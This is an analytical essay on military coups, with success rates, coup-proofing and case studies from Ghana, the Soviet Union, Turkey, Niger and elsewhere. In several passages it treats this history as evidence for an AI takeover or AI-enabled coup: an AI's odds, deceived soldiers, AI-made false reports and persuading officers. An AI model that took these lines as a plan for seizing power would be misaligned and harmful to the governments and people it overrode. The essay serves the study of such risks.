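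*Revolutions and the Military* (Koehler and Albrecht 2019) identifies 77 mass uprisings against undemocratic governments between 1945 and 2014, each large and sustained enough to threaten the regime. The military attempted a coup in 22 of them, and all 22 attempts succeeded. In the other 55 no officers tried, even though the ruler looked weak, and Koehler and Albrecht suggest that many preferred to wait and see. The 22 successes therefore don't show that any officer who strikes during an uprising will win. The coups came mainly from the military leadership, whose members were often already meeting in the crisis room and could find out where their colleagues stood.

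There are other signs that plotters choose their moment. According to Hale, the share of coups that succeed has risen as coups have become rarer, and he infers that plotters have become more careful. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded (67 per cent). With so few attempts, 12 or more would succeed about 12 per cent of the time even if each had only a 50 per cent chance.

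Some plotters have little choice but to act. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his command. An officer in that position may attempt a coup despite poor odds because doing nothing also looks ruinous. Other plotters overestimate their support. If such attempts are common, the record includes some fairly hopeless coups, which may partly explain the 29 per cent rate for combat officers.

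Datasets also miss abandoned plots that never come to light. A group that sounds out six colonels, gets four refusals and gives up has in a sense failed at a coup, but it goes unrecorded unless someone informs on it. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies are only those that were discovered. If, for illustration, another 1,000 plots left no trace, the success rate would be 472 out of 2,161, or 22 per cent.

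The relevant figure for an AI system depends on what it can do. If it could judge as well as past plotters when a government is about to fall, wait for that moment, and then do what those plotters did, its odds might resemble those of launched attempts. If it matched them only in the size of its force, the better comparison would be the odds for a random battalion, which nobody knows.

### Where coups happen

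Powell and Thyne found coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Albrecht and colleagues' data show a similar pattern up to 2017. The table's last column gives the success rate each region would have had if its elite and combat officers had succeeded at the worldwide rates of 76.4 and 29 per cent respectively.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2017 | Actual success rate | Rate expected from plotters' positions alone |
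|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 46% | 45% |
| Americas | 142 | 50% | 49% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 47% | 47% |
| Asia | 62 | 56% | 55% |
| Europe | 15 | 27% | 48% |

Outside Europe, the two columns hardly differ. Asia's higher success rate, for example, is about what one would expect given that combat officers led only 45 per cent of its coups, compared with 66 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Europe's 15 attempts, 4 of them successful, are too few to show much. Regions therefore differ a great deal in how often plotters attempt coups but, after accounting for the plotters' positions, very little in how often coups succeed. This is roughly what one would expect if plotters everywhere wait for similar odds of success.

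Coups are more common in poor countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts 29 coups and coup attempts from 2010 onwards, 22 of them in countries in the lowest tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Thailand is the obvious exception, with about twenty coups since 1932, even though its economy has been one of the fastest-growing in the world since 1960. The article also reports Singh's finding that another attempt is more likely in a country where a coup has succeeded.

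Scholars have proposed about a hundred causes of coups without reaching a consensus (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt 2016, *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*). Belkin and Schofer distinguish the short-term crises that set off a coup from the lasting features that make a country vulnerable to one (2003, *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*). They measure vulnerability by the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and the history of past coups.

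In *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, master's students at the London School of Economics analysed 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and reported that over 90 per cent of coups took place under non-democratic governments. The best predictor by far was how much influence the military already had over the government. A coup in the previous five years raised the predicted risk by about 10 percentage points. Rich, established democracies do well on all three measures. Economic growth and poverty predicted little by themselves, so wealth may protect countries mostly through the institutions that tend to come with it.

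According to the students, full democracies are safer because officers who dislike a president can wait for voters to remove him, and because a junta that overthrew an elected government would face sanctions and lose foreign aid. Forethought's explanation is that soldiers in full democracies expect one another to be loyal. Countries that rig their elections have little of this protection, and the students found them especially vulnerable.

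It is less clear whether public support protects a government. Singh, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), says there is no evidence that popular opinion affects coups. He bases this on 300 hours of interviews in Ghana, covering ten attempts, and on his own worldwide statistics. But Good Authority, a website where political scientists discuss current events, noted after the 2016 attempt in Turkey that coups against democracies usually target highly unpopular leaders. Both could be true if officers pay attention to unpopularity mainly in democracies, which have too few coups to affect a worldwide average much.

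Good Authority also observed that recent coup attempts in democracies were more likely than not to succeed. Such attempts are rare, and both facts could be explained if officers in a democracy move only when the government is already in deep trouble. In that case, we can learn little from their high success rate about what would happen if a battalion tried to seize a stable democracy on an ordinary day. Almost nobody has tried that, so there is hardly any evidence about how the rest of the army would respond. An AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup in the United States or Western Europe would be an attempt of this kind.

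### Coup-proofing

Rulers who can't count on their armies' loyalty often try to make coups harder, a practice scholars call coup-proofing. James Quinlivan helped popularize the term in 1999 with a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers gave the most sensitive commands to relatives and to members of their own sect or tribe. They also built a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and each other. The second army can be much smaller than the regular one because it mainly has to deal with disloyal units near the capital.

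Syria had eight coups between 1949 and 1970, according to Hale. Hafez al-Assad and then his son Bashar ruled from then until civil war began in 2011. Iraq had five coups between 1936 and 1968, after which the Baath party stayed in power until the American-led invasion of 2003. Hale credits coup-proofing for the end of the coups, and the timing fits. But these governments also repressed their opponents brutally and paid off their supporters, so two cases aren't enough to tell how much the rival armies contributed.

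Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) compares, across many countries, two ways rulers try to prevent coups. A ruler can divide his forces so that plotters find it hard to coordinate, or he can spend generously on the army so that it has less reason to plot. Powell expected the spending to also make the army more capable of seizing power if it did turn against the ruler. The LSE students add that the money tends to run out in an economic crisis, when officers have the most to complain about.

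De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, studied counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps several armed bodies outside one another's command. Using new data on states' security forces over time and sixteen case studies, she found that counterbalancing makes a coup less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for units to communicate or coordinate.

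Her explanation starts with the threat that a successful coup poses to the counterweight. The new rulers have every reason to disband a presidential guard or militia created to stop them, or at least to put it under the army. They may promise not to, but the guard can't rely on that. Its commander is therefore like the one in the earlier example who set a very high value on the government's survival, and a radio announcement would have to be very convincing to win him over.

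Twelve of the sixteen coups examined in De Bruin's book failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, and the inability to make believable promises explained the outcomes better than problems of coordination did. Sixteen cases can show how counterbalancing works but are too few to measure how much difference it makes. De Bruin also found only a weak correlation between a country's military strength and whether coups there succeed. This supports the idea that the size of the army facing the plotters matters less than one would think, although Hale's argument about Turkey suggests the opposite.

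Selection also complicates De Bruin's main result, that coups fail more often in counterbalanced states. If rival forces deterred the weaker plotters, those who still tried would be unusually strong and would succeed more often. Deterrence of that kind therefore can't explain her result and may even hide part of the effect. But if counterbalancing provoked hasty attempts by officers who felt threatened, those attempts would often fail even if the rival force did little to stop them.

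An early paper by De Bruin, summarised in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, found that counterbalancing the military with rival forces often sets off the coups it is meant to prevent, though it makes them less likely to succeed. Powell's doctoral dissertation concluded that coup-proofing does prevent coups, but his measure covers more than rival forces, which may explain part of the disagreement. A review of De Bruin's book published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo sides with her, as the reviewer's own research had left him doubtful that counterbalancing prevents coups at all. A ruler's own guard can also turn on him, as Niger's did in 2023.

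Counterbalancing can also make a failed coup much bloodier. Most coups end quickly because one side gives up, but a force that expects to be disbanded if it gives up has a reason to keep fighting. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin compares a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with a 1965 coup there that became a civil war. Powell found in a dissertation that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had divided their forces heavily and the risk of a coup was also high. Perhaps this is because a ruler who fears his own army would rather tolerate rebels in the provinces than give his generals the means to defeat them.

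## Cases of success: how many soldiers it took

The main coup datasets don't record how many soldiers took part, so evidence of how few a coup needs has to come from individual cases. The number depends on which of three groups is counted. The plotters know the plan in advance. The movers leave barracks to carry it out, often without knowing what it is for. The rest of the army could defend the government, but in most successful coups it largely stands aside.

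The number of soldiers who plot a coup, the number who carry it out and the number who stand aside can differ widely. When soldiers removed President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966, a handful of men had plotted, about 600 set out for the capital, and more than 11,000 stood aside.

The table lists seven successful coups. *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970), by the South African journalist Ruth First, describes the coups in Togo and Sierra Leone and the first of the three in Ghana. The figure for the size of Ghana's army comes from the political scientist Robert Dowse.

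| Coup | Who moved at the start | Size of the army | Deaths | What the rest of the army did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, 1963 | A group of ex-soldiers | 250 | President Olympio | Installed a civilian government under his rival |
| Ghana, 1966 | 600 soldiers | About 14,600 (ratio 1 in 24) | 27 at most, by a plotter's count; about 1,600, by Nkrumah's | One brigade joined late; most others stayed in barracks |
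| Sierra Leone, 1968 | About a dozen, mostly privates | – | Unclear | Soldiers turned on their officers |
| Ghana, 1979 | A corporal and some comrades | – | The army's commander and several others | Split, and fought for much of a day |
| Suriname, 1980 | 16 sergeants | – | Unclear | Did not restore the government |
| Liberia, 1980 | 17 soldiers and sergeants | – | President Tolbert; the new rulers shot 13 officials ten days later | Did not restore the government |
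| Ghana, 1981 | Eight ex-soldiers | – | Unclear | Hardly reacted at first; some troops later fought the coup |

Only the 1966 row has a ratio because the later rows give the number of people who started a coup, and dividing a dozen instigators by a whole army would be a poor measure of the force that won. In Sierra Leone, the dozen struck at two barracks, one in the capital and one near the frontier, and announced that they had arrested the entire officer corps. They could hardly have done so unless many other soldiers helped or let it happen.

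Togo's coup also looks smaller than it was. President Sylvanus Olympio had refused to take 626 Togolese veterans of the French army into his own army of 250. A group of these veterans surrounded his house and shot him. Nobody seems to have counted the group, but the veterans he had refused outnumbered his army by more than two to one.

Even Ghana's ratio depends on when one stops counting. Colonel A. K. Ocran, one of the coup's leaders, said two weeks later that 3,000 men had carried it out, according to Keesing's Record of World Events' *Initial Measures of New Regime* (1966). That would be one soldier in five. The figure of 600 also comes from the plotters, but Nkrumah gives the same number in *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events*, although he disputes nearly everything else they said. The two figures are compatible, since 600 men drove south and Ocran's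 brigade joined them the next morning.

The death tolls are much harder to reconcile. Ocran had a reason to understate them, and Nkrumah, who was writing in exile from what supporters told him, had a reason to exaggerate them.

### Ghana, 24 February 1966

The main plotters were Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka, who commanded a brigade at Kumasi; Major Akwasi Afrifa of the same brigade; and John Harlley, the head of police. On 15 February Kotoka and Harlley chose a date when Nkrumah would be travelling to Hanoi.

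Six hundred men started south from Tamale, in northern Ghana, at 4 a.m. on the 23rd, according to a coup-maker's account in the Ghanaian journal The Legon Observer (1967). They thought they were on an exercise to test their readiness for a campaign against Rhodesia. Kotoka had not told any battalion commander the real purpose. Police posts along the road reported the convoy, but their reports went to Harlley or his deputy.

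Kotoka only then approached Ocran, who commanded the brigade in Accra. The plotters had realised very late that they would fail without his men and armoured cars. Ocran agreed because he thought he would find it hard to explain the approaching column to the government. He then tried to postpone the coup because he hadn't reached all his commanders, but the convoy was already on the road. That evening he and the officers he could find agreed to tell their troops the story that the president's guard had mutinied and they had to suppress it.

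During the night some of Ocran's men began making arrests too early. Major-General Charles Barwah, who was commanding the army while its chief was abroad, telephoned Ocran to say he had heard that the head of military intelligence was under arrest. Ocran promised to investigate. Ten minutes later a platoon sent by Kotoka reached Barwah and shot him when he resisted. The commander of the president's guard escaped and warned the palace, Flagstaff House. Ministers alerted the heads of the navy and air force, who went to the defence ministry to rally the army.

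At 6 a.m. Kotoka announced on the radio that the army and police had taken over. The palace was still holding out and Ocran's brigade had not appeared, so he was doing what Singh calls "making a fact", claiming control before he had it. According to Nkrumah, only eight of the 124 men sent to take the radio station had got through, but listeners had no way of knowing this.

Ocran spent those hours in the government's operations room. The navy and air force chiefs, who outranked him, told him to put down the coup. He accepted their orders, stalled, and kept quiet about what he knew, even after the broadcast. At one point his contradictory orders nearly made his own men fight one another. When two of his battalion commanders came in, he gave them one set of instructions aloud, then whispered to them to arrest the two chiefs. He walked out with the prisoners as if he were one of them, and joined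 the coup three hours late.

Ocran later said he had delayed out of respect for senior officers, but First thinks he was making sure he wouldn't end up on the losing side. Although Ocran was one of the plotters, he behaved much like the commander in the earlier calculation who stays out until he is nearly certain who will win.

Another battalion of the guard regiment was 32 miles away and might have relieved the palace, but its commander, Major Tetteh, kept it where it was. A few days earlier, an old friend whom Kotoka trusted had apparently visited Tetteh, sympathised with him about his delayed promotion, and advised him not to move his troops if anything happened. The friend never mentioned a coup, and Tetteh may not have known who was behind it, but he had learned that at least one other officer expected him to do nothing.

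Ocran's troops had reached the palace by mid-morning. Many of the guards surrendered by 11 a.m., but others fought on until the next day. General Joseph Ankrah, whom the plotters had chosen as head of state, heard of the coup only once it was under way. The chief of defence staff declared his unconditional support from Addis Ababa on the 27th, three days after the outcome had become fairly clear.

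Most of this fits Singh's account of officers watching one another, but the rebels also fought a battle at the palace. Nkrumah puts the defenders at fewer than 100 and the attackers at about 600, while Keesing's Record of World Events gives about 200 guards. The rebels therefore outnumbered the defenders by between three and six to one, although the army as a whole outnumbered the rebels by 24 to one. The coup still nearly failed, which First attributes to its narrow support within the army.

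### Ghana, 4 June 1979

According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh distinguishes coups by the top, middle and lower ranks because each group has different options. Junior soldiers can't order a battalion to stay in barracks or send a convoy south on a false exercise, but they can refuse to obey, and in 1979 that was enough to bring down Ghana's military government.

Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings had led a failed uprising on 15 May. His trial made him popular with the lower ranks, and he was due back in court on the morning of 4 June. Before the hearing, an air force corporal freed him from detention in Accra and took him to the radio station, according to the newsletter Africa Confidential. Other accounts credit a lance corporal who organised a group of comrades.

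"The ranks have just taken over the destiny of this country," Rawlings said in a broadcast that allAfrica reprinted 45 years later. He begged his fellow officers not to resist, saying the soldiers were full of hatred and would shed blood. He can't have known whether the ranks as a whole had taken over. But an officer who heard the broadcast had to wonder whether his own men would still follow him, and it was dangerous to test that by ordering them to fight.

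The army's commander, Major-General Neville Odartey-Wellington, did resist. He drove to the radio station in an armoured car, shot his way in and announced that the coup had failed. If he had stopped there, his announcement might have offset the rebels' claim. But he also invited Rawlings to talks, which must have made listeners doubt that Rawlings had lost. Rawlings, who had apparently left Accra by plane, returned and attacked the general's position with armoured cars. Odartey-Wellington refused to surrender, and the rebels shot him dead as they stormed a police station.

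A writer who lived through that day recalls in Graphic Online's *June 6, 1979 and related matters (2)* that people heard announcements for and against the coup, and by midday could tell a new junta was in place. He wrote with hindsight, and in other accounts the fighting continued through the day. Either way, the outcome became clear within hours after a corporal opened a cell.

No good figure exists for how many soldiers had joined by then. Only a few took part at dawn, but clearly many more had joined by evening, since Rawlings had armoured cars to fight with. People who describe this as a coup by a few men are counting only those who were there at the start.

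### The people who did not move

If Ocran's figure of 3,000 is right and about 200 guards fought for Nkrumah, then about 11,400 soldiers, or 78 per cent of the army, neither joined the coup nor defended him. If only the original 600 are counted as taking part in the coup, the share is about 95 per cent. The estimate is rough, because some soldiers were abroad or too far away to matter, but most of the army stood aside.

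Most privates probably never faced a choice, and many would have learned of the coup from the radio. Tetteh's battalion, for example, stayed in barracks because one man decided that it should. The outcome in 1966 therefore depended on the decisions of a small number of people, perhaps a few dozen commanders. This helps a challenger who can reach those commanders, but any one of them can also bring a large unit into the fight against him.

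The soldiers who carried out the coup had hardly chosen to do so either. Kotoka's men expected an exercise, and Ocran's believed they were defending the state against mutineers. A count of 600 soldiers leaves this out, and it also leaves out the police, who ran the country for the first day and rounded up Nkrumah's leading supporters. The police used lists that Harlley's officers had drawn up under the pretext that these people might need protection. Dowse puts the police at about 14,000 by the late 1960s, so the plotters had a second force about as large as the army, with a radio network linking 126 towns and districts.

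For the argument about AI, soldiers who are deceived into taking part in a coup may matter as much as soldiers who stand aside. As their brigade commander, Kotoka needed only to give 600 men an order they would recognise as normal, rather than persuade them to overthrow their president.

### Whether small numbers were enough

In every case in the table, the plotters had some advantage besides their numbers, and nearly all attacked a government already in trouble.

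| Coup | What the plotters already had | State of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Togo, 1963 | Military training, a shared grievance and possibly the sympathy of French advisers | The ruling party's youth movement had just split away |
| Ghana, 1966 | A brigade, the police and the police radio network | President abroad; reserves down from about £240 million in 1957 to £12 million |
| Sierra Leone, 1968 | Membership of the army and access to two barracks | A junta that both civilians and its own soldiers resented |
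| Ghana, 1979 | Comrades in the camp where Rawlings was in custody, and his popularity | A military government at odds with its junior ranks |
| Suriname, 1980 | Membership of the army and a network built around a soldiers' union | In a dispute with those soldiers |
| Liberia, 1980 | Membership of the army and weapons | Troops had shot about 70 people during protests over rice prices the year before |
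| Ghana, 1981 | Three armoured cars, which they seized, and Rawlings's name | The economy had collapsed and ministers faced claims of bribery |

The ex-soldiers in Togo, and those in Ghana in 1981, come closest to being outsiders. In Ghana, eight ex-soldiers seized the armoured cars on 31 December, but there was little response until word spread that Rawlings was behind it, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. The force was no larger after that news spread.

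Even Rawlings met some armed resistance. A former sergeant later testified that he was among the troops who moved from Takoradi, on the coast, to put down the 1981 coup, and that a bullet grazed his neck in the fighting (GhanaWeb, *Regional News of Thursday, 4 March 2004*, 2004).

Weak government could explain much of the success of small groups. Kandeh, in *Coups from Below*, treats coups by the lowest ranks in Africa as a symptom of state failure, where leaders have neither built lasting institutions nor relieved mass poverty. The journalist Victoria Brittain, in *Ghana's Precarious Revolution*, describes the government that Rawlings overthrew in 1981 as a small elite living off corruption. She is sympathetic to Rawlings, but nobody seems to think the government was strong.

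But many weak governments survive, sometimes because foreign troops intervene. In January 1964 soldiers in Tanganyika, Uganda and Kenya mutinied over pay and promotion. British troops ended all three mutinies, although the one in Tanganyika had nearly become a coup. It may take foreign intervention, First suggests, to stop an army's pay strike from becoming a coup. If so, the plotters in several of the successful coups also depended on foreign armies staying out.

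Rank mattered more in South Korea in May 1961. Park Chung Hee was a major general, and his fellow plotters included the chief of staff of the Second Army and a marine general. The chief of staff of the entire army became the coup's nominal head, and cadets from the military academy marched in its support.

### Niger, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau

Recent seizures also began with people who were already well placed. In Niger in 2023, the Presidential Guard was holding the president, so the generals could not attack the palace without risking his life. The guard was a small part of Niger's forces, but no other unit of its size could have put the generals in that position.

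Madagascar's coup in October 2025 began during mass protests. CAPSAT, an army personnel and administration unit, refused to act against the demonstrators and joined them. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military was taking power. The same unit had helped Rajoelina into office in 2009. The case fits Koehler and Albrecht's finding that officers who attempt a coup during a mass uprising nearly always succeed. However, it is hard to tell how much CAPSAT contributed to Rajoelina's fall and how much the protests had already weakened him.

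The coup in Guinea-Bissau a month later is even weaker evidence. If President Embaló was right to blame the army's chief of staff, the challenger already commanded the army and had few people to win over. Some observers suspected instead that Embaló had arranged his own removal because he was losing an election, which would make the event closer to a self-coup.

### Successes chosen with hindsight

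The table lists only successes, so it can't show how often very small groups succeed. It leaves out several cases from Ghana alone. Rawlings failed in May 1979 and succeeded less than three weeks later in the same army. According to The Legon Observer, one of the coup-makers had wanted, before 1966, to turn another exercise into an advance on Accra with about 1,000 men. Nothing came of the plan, although that force would have been larger than the one that later drove south. Several groups also tried to overthrow Rawlings during his early years in power, and The Strategy Bridge criticises Singh for leaving out those failures.

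## Cases of failure: small forces that took key sites and still lost

If officers back the side they expect to win, a coup that fails after a strong start should include a moment when they stopped expecting the plotters to win. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters themselves seem to have stopped expecting to win.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister, the head of the KGB (the security service) and several other senior officials declared a state of emergency. They had already confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. They controlled state television and sent about 4,000 soldiers and some 350 tanks into Moscow. But they had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, in June. He reached the Russian parliament, climbed onto a tank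 and called the coup illegal, and that evening's state news programme showed him doing it.

According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side then used misinformation to convince the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that soldiers were leaving them in great numbers. The plotters lost confidence too. They were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed on the third day. Three civilians had died, all in a clash with armoured vehicles on the second night.

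The defence minister and other senior generals backed the coup, though the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed it. Coups led by generals usually succeed, and for that reason Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge, finds Singh's chapter on this one compelling.

It is less clear how much the misinformation contributed. The final order never came, so nobody knows how many soldiers would have obeyed it. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was to lead the assault, later said they had refused to take part. If so, the plotters were right to doubt their troops and might have lost even without Yeltsin's exaggerations. The officers may also have refused because they did not want to kill civilians in front of an elected parliament, a reason outside Singh's theory. Their testimony isn't conclusive, because by the time they gave it, they could be proud of having refused.

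This force was not small, so the case supports only part of the argument from coups. It suggests that superior force doesn't decide the outcome, but also that changing expectations can ruin a coup that has nearly everything else it needs.

### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish plotters did much of what Singh would have recommended. On the evening of 15 July 2016 they occupied the state broadcaster, TRT, and made a presenter read a statement that the armed forces had taken control of the country. Soldiers also took over the television channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, according to The Strategy Bridge. The plotters held the chief of the general staff hostage, and their aircraft bombed the parliament.

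Turkey's general staff later counted 8,651 soldiers on the plotters' side, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. That is fourteen times the 600 men who set out for Accra in 1966, although those 600 were about 4 per cent of Ghana's army. The Turkish figure includes more than 1,200 cadets. Many of the cadets and conscripts said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. About 250 people died, not counting plotters, and more than 2,000 were injured.

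The plotters failed to catch President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday on the coast. Soon after midnight he appeared on CNN Türk in a video call, on a phone the presenter held up to the camera, and asked people to go out into the streets. Viewers now knew that he was alive and free, and that millions of others had seen him too. The commander of the Istanbul-based First Army said on television that the plotters were only a small group. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

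Timing also hurt the plotters. According to Turkish prosecutors, they had planned to start at 3 a.m. but moved the coup to the evening because they feared the intelligence service had found them out. Most of the country was still awake when it began.

Orbach uses this case to make two criticisms of Singh. The first is that a single broadcast can no longer settle a coup. That is fairly easy to reconcile with Singh's theory, since the president and a general soon contradicted the TRT statement.

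The other criticism is that Singh dismisses street protests too quickly. In Turkey, soldiers fired on the crowds in some places and surrendered to them in others. But loyal police and troops were fighting the plotters on the same night, so it is hard to say whether the crowds alone would have stopped the coup. The coup's failure also fits Hale's view that a Turkish coup can hardly succeed without the top commanders.

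Orbach expects future plotters to recruit allies in the media beforehand and to make their opponents' news look fake. AI-generated false reports could make this easier.

### Benin, December 2025

Some incumbents have also had help from abroad. On 7 December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. They had attacked his residence, but his guards had driven them off. Around midday the interior minister said loyal forces had foiled the attempt.

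Nigeria intervened at Benin's request. Nigerian President Bola Tinubu's office said he sent fighter jets to take over Benin's airspace and help dislodge the plotters from the television station and a military camp where they had regrouped. Nigerian ground troops followed. Talon appeared on television that evening and said the situation was under control.

Talon's guards seem to have held his residence before the air strikes, so Nigeria probably helped finish off the coup rather than saving him from capture. But any undecided officer who saw the jets over Cotonou, Benin's largest city, could also tell that the plotters would now have to defeat Nigeria.

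### Niger, August 2026

Niger's junta may have needed its foreign help more. Xibaaru's *Niger : La mutinerie à Niamey prend fin après une journée de combats* (2026), relaying Radio France Internationale (RFI), reports that the first shots in Niamey came at about 1 a.m. on 29 August. Mutinous soldiers occupied Base 101 at the airport. Others tried to enter the palace grounds, but the presidential guard drove them back. State television went black for just over an hour.

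State media reported "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Later reports focused on a special forces battalion that the junta had created after the 2023 coup to fight jihadists. An opponent of the regime, quoted in allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), said the battalion had about a thousand soldiers and that the authorities had arrested some forty officers and sergeants, including a major they suspected of leading the revolt. A source quoted by RFI, in a report republished by allAfrica, said dozens or even hundreds of soldiers were in custody.

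None of these figures shows how many fought. The battalion was spread across western Niger, and the authorities arrested the major at Téra, well outside the capital. The death toll is also uncertain. Sahara Media reported that an official document named three dead presidential guards, but the authorities gave no full count for the mutineers.

The soldiers' motives are disputed. The defence ministry called the violence a "spontaneous outburst", but a week later the government blamed a French-led network in a communiqué printed in Sidwaya's *Tentative de déstabilisation* (2026). Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, points to the soldiers' own grievances in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Junior officers and frontline troops had taken heavy losses in a war they had little say in. Soldiers at a garrison in Termit had already mutinied over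 poor supplies in 2025 and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

Grievances like these could lead to either a mutiny or a coup. In allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies, leans towards a coup because the soldiers attacked the palace, the television station and the airport. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) finds too little public evidence to establish an organised plan to take power.

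If it was a coup, the plotters did very little to convince others that they were winning. Around midday, some eleven hours after the first shots, the soldiers at the base announced in an anonymous audio recording that the country's institutions were dissolved. An officer who heard it couldn't tell who was in charge or which units had joined. Some units were apparently open to persuasion, since Guichaoua says it was unclear all day which side the force at the television station would take. Many people were waiting to see what happened, which helped Tchiani in 2026, when his guard held the palace. The same kind of waiting had helped him in 2023, when his guard held the president.

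Guichaoua's main explanation is closer to the battle account. The palace was well defended, and the presidential guard was well equipped and more loyal to Tchiani than any other unit. The guard had received the best equipment and safest postings since 2023, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). That gave it a lot to lose, and counterbalancing works when it relies on such a force.

The Los Angeles Times' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) reports that analysts thought the fighting at the air base could have gone either way until Russian troops stepped in. Russia's Africa Corps had only 200 to 300 fighters in Niger, according to allAfrica, but its headquarters was beside the base. It reportedly used exploding drones to force some mutineers to surrender. Others surrendered after talks.

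Nathaniel Powell, an analyst at the consultancy Oxford Analytica, told the Associated Press that a foreign force has no local interests competing for its loyalty and may deter plotters by looking stronger than the national army. Such a force is also largely outside the game that Singh describes, because a Russian commander takes his orders from Moscow and would have little reason to change sides even if he heard that every colonel in Niger had done so. A few hundred soldiers may therefore be enough to save a government as well as to overthrow one.

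### Orbach's objection: Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1936

Singh's statistics begin in 1950, and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Orbach objects that this selection leaves out many coups in Europe and East Asia, including two he has studied. He argues that in both, loyalty to a person or an idea limited what anyone could lead officers to expect.

On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a meeting with Hitler and flew to Berlin, where the plotters ordered the reserve army to take over. For a few hours many officers believed the plotters' claim that the whole army had joined them. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and in the late afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive. Even some of the plot's supporters began to abandon it. Major Otto Remer, whose battalion had sealed off the government quarter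 on the plotters' orders, went to see Goebbels, who put him on the telephone to Hitler. Remer then turned his troops against the plotters.

So far this resembles Singh's own cases. Orbach explains why Hitler's survival mattered so much even though he was losing the war. Plotters and loyalists had all along believed that soldiers who revered Hitler would not follow their generals against him while he lived. Once officers knew he was alive, they could no longer believe the plotters' repeated claim that the entire army had joined.

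In Tokyo on 26 February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in a rising. They killed several political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. According to Orbach, the army's leadership was divided at first, the rebels' sympathisers had the better positions, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered his generals to put down the rising and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The rebels considered him divine and claimed to be freeing him from treacherous advisers. Their senior allies abandoned them, their soldiers deserted, and the rising ended within days without a battle.

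Singh could reply that loyalty worked through expectations in both cases. A general in Tokyo who sympathised with the rebels still had to consider what the other generals would do after the emperor's order, and they all knew that the others would obey it. The rebels' senior allies changed sides, although they presumably hadn't changed their opinions so quickly.

General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the reserve army in Berlin, also behaved much as Singh would expect. He knew of the plot and had neither joined nor reported it. When he learned that Hitler was alive, he refused to take part, and that night he had Stauffenberg shot. Waiting to see who would win did not save Fromm, whom the regime executed the following March.

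This reply seems right, but it gives up some of what made Singh's theory distinctive. If shared loyalties shape what officers expect of one another, then ideology does matter, and plotters can't make any outcome they like seem certain. If an officer devoted to the incumbent became convinced that the coup would win, Singh would still expect him to go along with it, while Orbach would think he might resist. The tipping-belief calculation allows for either, depending on how much the officer values the incumbent compared with his own safety.

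### Rabinowitz's objection: legitimacy before the message

Rabinowitz doubts that plotters can bring down a popular government with a broadcast. In The Strategy Bridge, she suggests that they may not even get access to a microphone unless the government is discredited, and that some early coups against Rawlings arguably failed because his government was popular. Turkey's failed coup shows that control of the media is not enough.

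Rabinowitz also uses one of Singh's Ghanaian cases against him. In April 1967 two lieutenants with about 120 men attacked the junta that had overthrown Nkrumah, and they killed Kotoka, who had led the convoy the year before. Singh says they came close to success because they controlled the messaging and created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. But by his own account, the attempt failed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, so she concludes that their loyalty mattered more than the plotters' messaging.

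Singh replies that the quality of the message matters as well as control of the airwaves. He cites Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela, which had widespread support but failed, in his view, because the plotters put out a garbled message. If he is right, an unpopular government isn't enough for a coup to succeed either. Even if loyalty explains why the 1967 attempt failed, the confusion helps to explain how only 120 men came close to overthrowing a government with an army of well over 10,000.

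A better reply may be that Rawlings failed in May 1979 and succeeded in June against the same military government. The government's legitimacy can't have changed much in under three weeks, but after his trial each soldier could see that others admired him too. Rabinowitz could answer that the trial also discredited the government, and nobody has measured either effect.

Both could be right if plotters need discontent to have a chance and effective messaging to take it. In that case, an AI system that was very good at persuading officers might still fail against a government that most of them wanted to keep.

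### What the failed attempts share

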